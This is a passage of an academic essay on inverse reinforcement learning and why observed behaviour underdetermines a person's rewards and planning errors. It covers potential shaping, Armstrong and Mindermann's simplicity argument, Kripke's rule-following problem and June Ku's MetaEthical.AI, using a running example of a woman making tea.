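Even with the right noisy planner and unlimited data, many reward functions still fit a person's behaviour. Suppose Nora is in a corridor with four places, A, B, C and D. The kitchen is at D, where her walk ends. She can step forwards or backwards, except at A, where she can only go forwards. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are three reward functions for her steps.

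| Step | Arriving | Getting closer | Turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C to D (kitchen) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | −0.171 |
| C to B | 0 | −1.1 | −0.19 |

In the "arriving" column, Nora gets a reward for reaching the kitchen. In the next, she gets rewards for making progress and a penalty for arriving. In the last, the kitchen is worth nothing to her and she only dislikes turning back. These are very different preferences, but all three predict the same behaviour. Under each of them, stepping forwards at B is better than stepping back by 0.171, so if Nora follows the junction model with a β of 10, she steps forwards there about 85% of the time.

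The trick is called *potential shaping*. Pick a number Φ for each place, with zero for the kitchen, and change the reward for each step like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next place) − Φ(this place)

For the "getting closer" column, Φ is 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. For "turning back", it is 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Over a whole walk, Nora gains each place's Φ when she arrives and loses it when she leaves, so the additions cancel except for −Φ of the place where she started. (The γ in the formula makes them cancel exactly despite the discounting.) Every walk from a given place therefore changes in value by the same amount, so this doesn't affect her choice between them.

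Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given noisy policy. Their planner has a Boltzmann form in which the person allows for her own future randomness. The probability π(a | s) of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s, which also makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

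Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s)

But Q is also the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Setting the two equal and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. They also explain why by counting the unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free choices, one for each state.

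The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward for an action is then just (1/β) log π(a | s), so the observer scores each action by how often Nora takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this trivial solution as a starting point for finding better ones. The trivial solution fits her behaviour perfectly but only restates it on a different scale, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward function has captured what someone wants.

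If Nora never made mistakes, even more reward functions would fit her behaviour. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a person who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. A noisy person also reveals how much better it is, since she makes small mistakes more often than large ones. This only works if the observer knows how noisy she is, because doubling all the rewards and halving β, which sets her noise level, would leave her behaviour unchanged.

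### The lever and the food

Suppose Nora now stands in front of two levers. She knows that the left one delivers food and the right one does nothing, and she nearly always presses the left. One reward function assigns 1 when food arrives. Another assigns 1 when she presses the left lever, whether or not food arrives. Under both, pressing left is worth 1 and pressing right is worth 0, so they predict the same behaviour for any β. As with the left-hand pot of tea, we can't tell them apart by observing more of the same behaviour.

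If someone swaps the levers and tells Nora, the two hypotheses come apart. She will press the right lever if she wanted food, and the left if she wanted the left lever pressed. (If nobody tells her, she will press the left lever in both cases, so the test also depends on her beliefs.)

Making the lever less reliable wouldn't have helped. Suppose it delivers food 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for food then averages 0.8 per press, the same as a flat reward of 0.8 for pressing. Changing one reward into the other moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), they prove that any two rewards that fit the same Boltzmann policy differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

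According to Skalse and colleagues, if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in a given application, the leftover ambiguity is harmless for that application. A machine that only has to press levers for Nora in the original room will press the left one under either hypothesis, and she will get her food. If the levers are swapped, the lever it should press depends on which hypothesis is true.

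In the corridor example, potential shaping preserves the best choices however the corridor changes, provided that the observer calculates the reward for any new step with the same Φ and that γ stays the same. If γ changes, the best choices can change too. Suppose a machine with a discount factor of 0.5 plans with the "getting closer" rewards. At C, entering the kitchen gives it a reward of −1. Stepping back to B gives −1.1, but returning to C then gives 0.8. At this discount factor, stepping back and returning is slightly better than entering the kitchen, so the machine paces between B and C for ever. With the "arriving" rewards, the same machine would walk straight into the kitchen.

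Skalse and colleagues have a much stronger result for changes in where actions lead. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change at all, then for any number, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new environment. Suppose the lever's reliability falls from 80% to 79%. A reward of 216.8 for food and −863.2 for no food averages 0.8 per press in the old room, as it should, but −10 in the new room, so a machine using it would not press the lever there.

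That reward function is absurd, and almost any sensible prior would rule it out. I wouldn't conclude from it that small changes in an environment are usually disastrous. The lever hypothesis is different because it needs no extreme numbers. Some people like pressing buttons, and liking to press the left lever is just as ordinary.

The best remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues show that two are often enough. If Nora has the same reward in both, and the environments differ enough in their discount rates or in where actions lead, then her two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this fails if the observer can shape the reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second and get the same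 new reward both times.

Swapping the levers doesn't quite pass this test. Suppose Nora always returns to the levers after seeing what came out. The observer could add 1 to every score at the levers and subtract 1/γ from every score at the next step, and the changes would cancel in both rooms. The lever hypothesis is still ruled out, because the scores change equally for both levers, and equally for food and no food. The observer can therefore say that she prefers food to nothing, but not how much she enjoys standing at the levers compared with seeing what comes out.

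### Choosing one reward anyway

Often there is no second environment, and a designer still has to use some reward. Economists have long dealt with a similar problem by *normalising*, which means fixing part of the answer by convention. A typical convention gives doing nothing a reward of zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that each convention in a broad class picks out exactly one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and gives a practical way to calculate it.

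The reward that a convention picks out is the true one only if the convention is true of the person. Suppose Nora wants food, which arrives one step after she presses the left lever, and all she can do then is wait. Her true reward is 1 for being in the state with food, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the convention assigns zero to waiting and, at the levers, where she can't wait, to pressing the right lever. The food state must then score zero, and the only reward that still fits gives 0.9 for pressing the left lever. Under this convention, Nora's desire for food is misread as a desire to press the lever.

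The paper's method relies on analysts to choose a convention using what they know about the domain, and anyone who knew that Nora was hungry would have chosen a different one. The paper also shows that the choice doesn't matter for comparing policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, which agrees with what Skalse and colleagues found. It does matter when the environment changes, such as when the levers move.

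Lazzati and Metelli start from the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and ask what to do in a new environment when nothing more is known. Many methods pick any reward in the set and hope it works there. At least one plans for the worst reward in the set, which can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to do well on average. Since the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, the policy that does best on average over a set of rewards is also the best policy for the average reward. So they calculate the average reward, or centre, of a bounded part of the feasible set and plan with that.

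With just the two lever hypotheses, the average reward is half a point for pressing the left lever and half a point for food. After the swap, each lever is worth half a point, so a machine that planned with this reward would rank them equally. That may be appropriate when it's unclear what Nora wants. But the average matches neither hypothesis about what she wants, so it shouldn't be read as a discovery about her.

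Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. In a single environment, some differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour, so no number of demonstrations would reveal them. Choosing environments makes sense if they are easy to change and a skilled demonstrator's time is expensive, as in a driving simulator. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in those where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantees assume that the demonstrator plans well in each new environment, which requires her to know that it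 has changed.

### Evidence of a desire and what the desire is for

The planner in IRL closely resembles Stalnaker's definition of desire, which Stanley calls the forward-looking part of the theory. Both go from what a person wants and how she pictures the world to what she will tend to do. The standard IRL methods use the real transition probabilities as her picture of the world, which assumes that her beliefs are true. They also include a measure of how much she wants one thing compared with another, which Stalnaker's definition lacks.

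Neither settles which result of pressing the lever Nora wants. If her beliefs are true, then when she presses the left lever, it goes down, food arrives in the tray, she tastes it and she stops being hungry. Taken on its own, Stalnaker's definition seems to count all of these results as things she wants. The observer can likewise place the rewards at any point in this sequence and still fit her behaviour. Causal theories of perception have a similar difficulty in settling whether Nora sees the tea or its image on her retina, since both are causes of her experience.

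Nora does seem to want the lever down, as a means to getting food. But neither Stalnaker's definition nor the observer's data directly distinguishes wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake. The natural way to draw the distinction is to ask what she would do if the left lever stopped delivering food. She would stop pressing it, but she would still go after food if it came from somewhere else.

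Here a theory of content has an advantage over a learning algorithm because it can appeal to dispositions, which cover what someone *would* do as well as what she does. If Nora would switch levers on learning of the swap, that is true of her now, even if nobody ever swaps them. A philosopher can therefore say that she wants food and that the observer hasn't seen the behaviour that would show it. The data would then be ambiguous only because the observer's evidence is incomplete, and there would still be a definite fact about what she wants.

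This won't always work, because at some point the philosopher, like the observer, runs out of differences in behaviour. Nora's dispositions might separate the lever from the food, and the food from the sight of it in the tray, but still not the food from its taste, because eating it and tasting it go together in nearly every situation she could recognise. She also can't act differently towards food and an imitation that she could never tell from food.

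Nora's pressing the lever is *evidence* of a desire because the desire helped to cause it. The desire is *for* food because food would satisfy it. If somebody removed the levers, Nora would still want food but would give no sign of it. Now suppose a brain scan revealed a state that was present whenever, and only when, she was about to press the left lever. An observer could detect that state perfectly and still not know whether it was a desire for food or for the lever to go down. The results on identifiability concern evidence, and like Bayes' theorem they take the modeller's labels as given.

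This suggests an objection to the whole comparison. A thermometer measures temperature, but it isn't a theory of what temperature is. Similarly, an engineer could say that IRL is a way of finding out what people want, and leave it to others to explain what makes it true that they want it. Abbeel and Ng's work is a good example, since their learner performs well and they don't claim that it finds the expert's reward.

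Many systems, however, use the result as though it settled the matter. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, defines the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's as a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function. In the formal model, that function defines what is good for the person. A designer who builds a system on this model has to supply a particular reward function, and that choice determines whether the system gives Nora lunch or a lever. When her behaviour fits more than one function, the designer's convention or prior decides which one the system uses.

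I think the engineer is right about what makes a desire a desire for food. Choosing a convention doesn't change what Nora wants, just as renumbering a thermometer doesn't warm the room. But we can check a thermometer against other thermometers and against a physical theory of what they all measure, and we have no comparable agreement about desire. A designer who fixes the last step by convention has therefore taken a position on what the principal's desire is for, even if he never meant to. If the machine then brings Nora a lever and she objects, her objection is new evidence, which the machine can use only if its designer treated the first answer as a guess.

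## Can behaviour show both what a person wants and how badly she plans?

In the lever example, the observer knew how Nora planned and only had to work out what she wanted. With a real person, he would have to work out both from the same behaviour.

Suppose Nora makes a pot of tea every morning. If the newspaper has come, she starts reading, forgets the pot, and pours the tea away an hour later when it's cold. Most people would say she wants hot tea and is forgetful. But her behaviour also fits someone who never forgets and likes to drink her tea on some mornings and pour it away on others. A machine built on the first description would remind her about the pot, while one built on the second would leave her alone.

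Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can show both what a person wants and how badly she plans. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, which is more surprising and harder to establish.

### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann make things as easy as possible for the observer. As at the levers, he knows where every action leads and knows Nora's whole policy π, so he can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. (Their policies give one definite action per state, but a state can include her whole history, so they can also represent habits that change.) Write p(R) for the policy that planner p produces from reward function R, which scores every action in every state from −1 to 1. A pair (p,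 R) is *compatible* with Nora's behaviour if

p(R) = π

By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Whether Nora wants hot tea, cold tea or no tea at all, this planner has her do exactly what she does now. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Requiring the planner and reward function to produce the observed policy together therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions.

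*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an observer who knows the planner can recover the reward up to a potential for each state. New environments can narrow the reward down further, but they don't help if he doesn't know the planner. If Nora changes levers after the swap, he can still say that she wants the left lever down and gets muddled whenever somebody moves things. He can treat all the rooms he has seen her in as one large environment, to which the theorem applies.

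Bayes' theorem shows where the missing information would have to come from. To find out how probable Nora's behaviour is given a reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is his prior over planners, and more data never makes it irrelevant. In the example of the three cups of tea, suppose he gives a probability of 0.99 to a β of 1 and 0.01 to a β of −1. After three cups, he thinks it 94% likely that she wants tea. After a thousand, he thinks it 99% likely, and more cups won't raise that figure, because he started out 99% sure that she doesn't choose perversely. If he had given the two values of β equal probability, he would still be at 50% after a thousand cups.

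How much could this cost Nora? The *regret* of a policy is the value of the best policy for her minus the value of this one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy π a machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose it has to bring her tea or coffee, and the drink she wants scores 1 and the other −1. Bringing the wrong drink gives the maximum regret, 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected score of 0, so its regret is 1 whichever drink she wants. No policy can guarantee less, because her behaviour is compatible with both a reward function and its negative, and a policy that does well on one does badly on the other.

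This is a worst case, because it gives the idea that Nora loathes everything she does the same weight as the idea that she likes tea. Nobody would design a machine that way. But any reason to dismiss the strange reward functions has to come from something other than her behaviour. One obvious reason is that the strange explanations are too complicated to believe.

### Simple ways to get a person wrong

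But some of the strange explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that each reproduce Nora's behaviour exactly. The table lists them with the ordinary explanation.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
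| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Let her pour the tea away |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from making tea |
| Sensible but forgetful | 1 for drinking hot tea, 0 for anything else | Remind her about the pot |

The greedy pair closely resembles the trivial solution that scores each action by how often Nora takes it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this trivial solution.

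Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior gives more probability to pairs with shorter programs. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

A program that writes out the simplest compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce Nora's policy. A few more short instructions then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they are "score 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for the others" and "take the action with the highest score". Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most a few more instructions to write out than the simplest compatible pair.

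A similar construction reverses any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the minus signs cancel. If the right account of Nora is that she wants hot tea and is forgetful, there is another, hardly longer, on which she wants to avoid hot tea and plans so badly that she drinks some whenever the newspaper is late.

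### Which steps have proofs

Theorem 1 needs no assumption about simplicity, and nobody disputes it. The results about simplicity have a formal and an informal version. In the formal version, Armstrong and Mindermann pick a constant c and consider only programming languages in which the short instructions add at most c to the length of the program. They prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair in complexity, and that each pair is within c of its negative.

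The informal version, Propositions 3 and 4, makes the same claims about any "reasonable" language. They argue for these claims but can't prove them, because nobody has defined a reasonable language. In ordinary languages, they note, finding the highest-scoring action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But they admit that someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes an extremely long program. The complexity of the same thing in two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like.

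When Occam's razor is used to choose between theories, the choice of language usually matters less as evidence comes in, because theories that make different predictions can eventually be told apart. Compatible pairs always make the same predictions, so no amount of evidence reduces the effect of the language. Even a small difference in length can be decisive. If the negated pair is ten bits longer than the right one, the usual prior favours the right one by about a thousand to one. But a language could just as easily have "take the lowest score" as a basic instruction, and the negated pair might then be shorter, so the choice of language would determine whether we conclude that people pursue what they value.

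Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the *reasonable* pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments for this.

Their first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the strength of this effect for each kind of goods and each person. This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but so is Nora's policy, which already contains the effects of all her biases. The shortest program for her policy might even represent what she wants and then apply her faulty planner to it, in which case the reasonable pair would be as simple as any other.

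The second argument is that even people who agree on what somebody does disagree about which parts of it are irrational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality depend on culture and on which arguments someone has heard, they contain information that isn't in the policy. This is a good argument about reasonable pairs, because the paper defines them by human judgement. It would be weaker against someone who thinks there's a truth about rationality that some of these people got wrong.

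The third argument is that people have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof, which seems right.

If the conjecture were false, the reasonable pair would be among the simplest, but the degenerate pairs would still be only a few instructions away from it. The conclusion that simplicity is not enough would therefore still hold, though in a weaker form that depends more on the choice of language.

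Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of an informal version by Armstrong, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every way of penalising complicated models in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time. The greedy pair looks slow, since it has to run Nora's whole policy once for each action it scores. But the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a Nora who is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the other half.

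Simplicity works well for predicting what Nora will do, but it can't decide between two accounts of her that agree on every prediction and recommend treating her differently. A sceptic might object that this argument proves too much, since a physicist could also move all the complexity of the universe out of its laws and into its initial conditions, and physicists haven't given up on simplicity. But physicists rarely have to act for the sake of the things they study.

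### Kripke on the person who forgets to carry

Philosophers had already discussed a similar problem about arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition.

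One reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry would mean some peculiar function that agrees with all her wrong answers, and nobody could be disposed to add badly. Saying that she means the function she would compute *if she made no mistakes* is circular, because what counts as a mistake depends on which function she means.

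Armstrong and Mindermann don't cite Kripke, but their argument is very similar in structure to his. A policy is a complete list of dispositions. The function a person means by "plus" corresponds to the reward function, and her tendency to slip belongs in the planner. The peculiar function that makes all her answers correct corresponds to the greedy pair, which gives Nora a reward for whatever she does. The indifferent pair would correspond to someone who means nothing by "plus" and just produces numbers. In both arguments, no list of what a person would do can separate her rule or her want from her errors, because any way of separating them fits the list.

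The arguments differ in what they allow as evidence. Kripke's sceptic asks what could make it true that she meant addition, and he will consider any fact about her, including facts about her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about what follows from her policy, so someone could accept it and still believe that a fact about Nora's brain makes her forgetful. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't need Kripke's other objection to dispositions, that they are finite while addition covers infinitely many numbers, because their observer has the complete policy.

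Kripke dismissed simplicity in a few lines because it can help someone choose between hypotheses but can't explain what the hypotheses mean. Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, assume that "Nora wants hot tea" already has a clear meaning, and argue that simplicity still doesn't single out that hypothesis.

The parallel is weakest on what counts as a mistake. Someone who means addition and answers 5 has gone wrong by the standard of the rule she was following. If Nora wants hot tea and doesn't get it, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and the error lies in how she tried to satisfy it. Teachers can also spot a forgotten carry because they know independently what addition is. Nobody observing Nora make tea has that kind of independent knowledge of what she wants on newspaper mornings, so in practice the observer is worse off than the teacher.

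### Opening up the planner

Two brains could follow the same policy through different internal processes. Philosophers such as Dretske and Stalnaker, who explain the content of mental states partly by their causes, could therefore accept the theorem and still say that a forgetful Nora differs internally from a contented one.

Armstrong and Mindermann explore this question with a poker example in an appendix. Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can only beat her if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money, and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. We could tell them apart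 by looking at her algorithm. If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

As they point out, this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and variables in the brain aren't labelled. Suppose an anatomist finds a quantity in Alice's brain that rises with the strength of her cards, and finds that she calls when it is high. She wants to win if the quantity is her estimate of her chance of winning, but she wants to lose if she has misunderstood the rules of poker and it is her estimate of her chance of *losing*. A causal theorist could say that it represents winning, because under normal conditions it goes up when she is likely to win. This is an advance on having only her policy,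 and it follows Stalnaker's strategy of using causes to fix beliefs and then using beliefs to fix desires. But the anatomist still has to say which conditions are normal, and he can't learn that from the brain.

Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong has since distinguished knowing an agent's behaviour, knowing its algorithm, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on. He thinks simplicity is a good guide to choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but not among the many labellings that fit the same algorithm. For example, if the only requirement is that beliefs and preferences feed into a part that selects actions, one can label a few wires as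 the beliefs and preferences and the rest of the brain as the action selector. This recreates the indifferent planner, which Armstrong would exclude by requiring more of anything labelled a preference, such as that it change more slowly than beliefs do.

That requirement is plausible, but it is part of a theory of what preferences are, and nobody discovers it by tracing connections in a brain. Shojaeenejad made a similar complaint about Whyte's theory.

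Armstrong's informal version of the argument includes a machine simple enough to describe completely. Its whole algorithm is to press a red button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a green button until someone flips the switch again, and so on. The machine may want to press red, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press green, in which case the switch frees it from some constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants.

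One reader replied that the answer depends on biology. If the machine were an animal and pressing green made it less fit, the switch would be damaging it. Millikan and Papineau would probably like this reply, since it uses function to decide what counts as an error. However, Armstrong and Mindermann deny that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, and few people would want a machine to serve their reproductive fitness. A defender of the functional view can say that a desire for tea has the function of getting tea, even if evolution favoured such desires because they helped people to survive. But drinking tea aids survival through further steps, so she would have to explain why the desire is for tea and not for one of those later steps.

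Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that having preferences isn't a fact about an agent at all, and that attributing them is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose. Humans instinctively interpret one another in similar ways, so their interpretations feel like observations. A commenter, Veedrac, objected with an analogy to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, many reward functions might represent Nora equally well on paper even though she really does like tea. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe people as having any specific preferences.

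The theorem doesn't establish this stronger view. It shows that the policy doesn't determine the reward, and it would follow that there's no fact about the reward only if the policy contained all the relevant facts. Veedrac thinks a person's inner states count as well. The dispute is then about whether those states determine how they should be interpreted, which neither the theorem nor the analogy settles.

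### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has tried to write the missing step from brains to wants in full, as computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the project, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The code is a definition that nobody could run on a real brain. Ku says the only strictly uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace.

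The first step in Ku's method is to find a *decision algorithm*, which describes a brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of bare physical states. The algorithm must have the same structure as the brain's causal processes, and it should compress the brain's behaviour as well as possible. It should also maximise *charity*, the extent to which it represents the person as reasonable. The second step is to assign content to the states. The simplest states refer to their own sensory occurrence, and more complex contents are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensation".

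The structural condition should exclude the degenerate pair with the indifferent planner, because that planner is in effect a giant look-up table, which doesn't match the steps by which Nora's brain gets her to the teapot. The negated pair is harder to exclude. Under this description, the brain state that Ku's method would interpret as a strong preference for tea is a strong aversion, and the process that selects the most preferred option is one that selects the most disliked. The new description leaves the causes and effects in her brain unchanged and compresses her behaviour about as well as the old one, so only charity counts against it.

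So picking out the "reward" part of a brain does need an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and Ku states it openly. It is a far smaller assumption than a list of Nora's biases, because one principle covers every brain and the causal model determines much of the rest. But charity needs a standard of what is reasonable, which somebody has to supply.

In a discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter doubted that the inside of a brain is the right place to look for what a person wants. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, we can't say whether the thermostat keeps the room near a set temperature or drives it away from that temperature. Connecting it to the other appliance reverses its apparent purpose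 without changing anything inside it. Looking at the wires would show what the thermostat does, but not whether an electrician had made a mistake, which depends on what he meant to build.

Ku answered that simple systems refer only to their own sensory states. A system refers to the outside world when its reasoning is better explained by contents like "the cause of this sensation". This resembles the upper levels of Shojaeenejad's theory, where Nora learns to care about the difference between cherries and a cherry-like taste. The commenter asked for whom the explanation would be better. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle in Nora's brain would predict her perfectly without mentioning beliefs or wants. One could reply that Ku's method only compares decision algorithms with one another, so the being's physical calculation isn't a competitor. That seems fair, but it means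 the method starts from the decision to describe Nora as someone with beliefs and preferences.

Ku also wants to find more than Nora's present preferences. According to *new metaethical ai summary and q and a at uc berkeley*, a brain's rational utility function is the one its own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". When a questioner asked how anyone could measure the distortion, Ku answered that people also have higher-order standards about what to value and how to decide, and that better decisions are the ones that satisfy these standards. Nora's own standards therefore partly determine what counts as her mistake. But these standards are also states of her brain, so the method has to find them there in the same way that it finds her desire for tea.

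### Learning the planner from data

Training a neural network in the usual way to work out Nora's planner wouldn't be enough to avoid these problems, as Christiano explains in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a programmer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a human would do after every possible sequence of observations. The programmer only has to find some reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano calls this the *easy* goal inference problem, but he considered it wide open.

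Training normally makes a network more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Nora would reproduce her mistakes, including forgetting the tea. To do better than she does, a machine needs an error model that specifies which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspects that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer people were looking for. A mature cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined.

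Shah and colleagues tested how far a demonstrator's way of planning can be learned in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They represented the planner as a network that imitates a standard planning algorithm, with parameters that can adjust to fit a biased demonstrator. Because behaviour alone doesn't determine the planner, they needed further assumptions. In one version, the network learned from demonstrators whose rewards the experimenters already knew. In another, it started as a noisily rational planner and then adapted to the demonstrator's behaviour, on the assumption that the true planner was not too different.

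The results were mixed. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences about the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a network only approximates exact planning, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a compromise between learning from data and building in known human biases. Better networks than those of 2019 might well reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for known rewards or a sensible starting point.

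*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and makes more use of known rewards. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or someone can label it, then training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the planner. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to make hot drinks, watch them forget the pot, train a model on their behaviour, and apply it to Nora. The researchers have to assume that the volunteers wanted what they were paid to want, and that Nora makes the same sorts of mistake when pursuing her own goals. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but the volunteers' behaviour doesn't establish either, because the theorem applies to them too.

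Nora might also improve. Earlier work on modelling human error mostly assumed that a person's policy stays fixed, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption. It also assumes less about the person than earlier work on assisting a human learner, which treated her as noisily optimal or as a greedy learner. If Nora gradually stops forgetting the pot, the observer could conclude that forgetting it was a mistake, or that she hates hot tea and is getting steadily worse at avoiding it. To rule out the second explanation, he has to assume that people's behaviour tends to move towards what they want. This is weaker than assuming that they already plan well, and it is probably true of most people making tea.

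Christiano thinks that in sufficiently narrow domains, people behave rationally enough for a simple error model to be approximately right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the routes of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers fit it well. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences and it is much less clear which choices are mistakes.

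## What happens when the model of human error is wrong?

Most preference inference uses the same simple error model, Boltzmann rationality. The formula is older than machine learning. Psychologists and economists derived it in different ways, and their derivations show what kinds of mistakes it allows.

### Where Boltzmann noise comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published his *choice axiom* in 1959. It implies that the ratio between a person's chances of picking two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If Nora picks tea three times as often as coffee, she should still do so when juice is also available. Each option then has a fixed strength, and the probability that she picks it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Writing the strength as exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann formula.

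The axiom gives wrong predictions when options resemble each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose Nora likes tea and coffee equally and chooses each half the time. If somebody puts out a second, identical pot of tea, the axiom implies that she will have coffee only a third of the time, when surely she would still have it about half the time.

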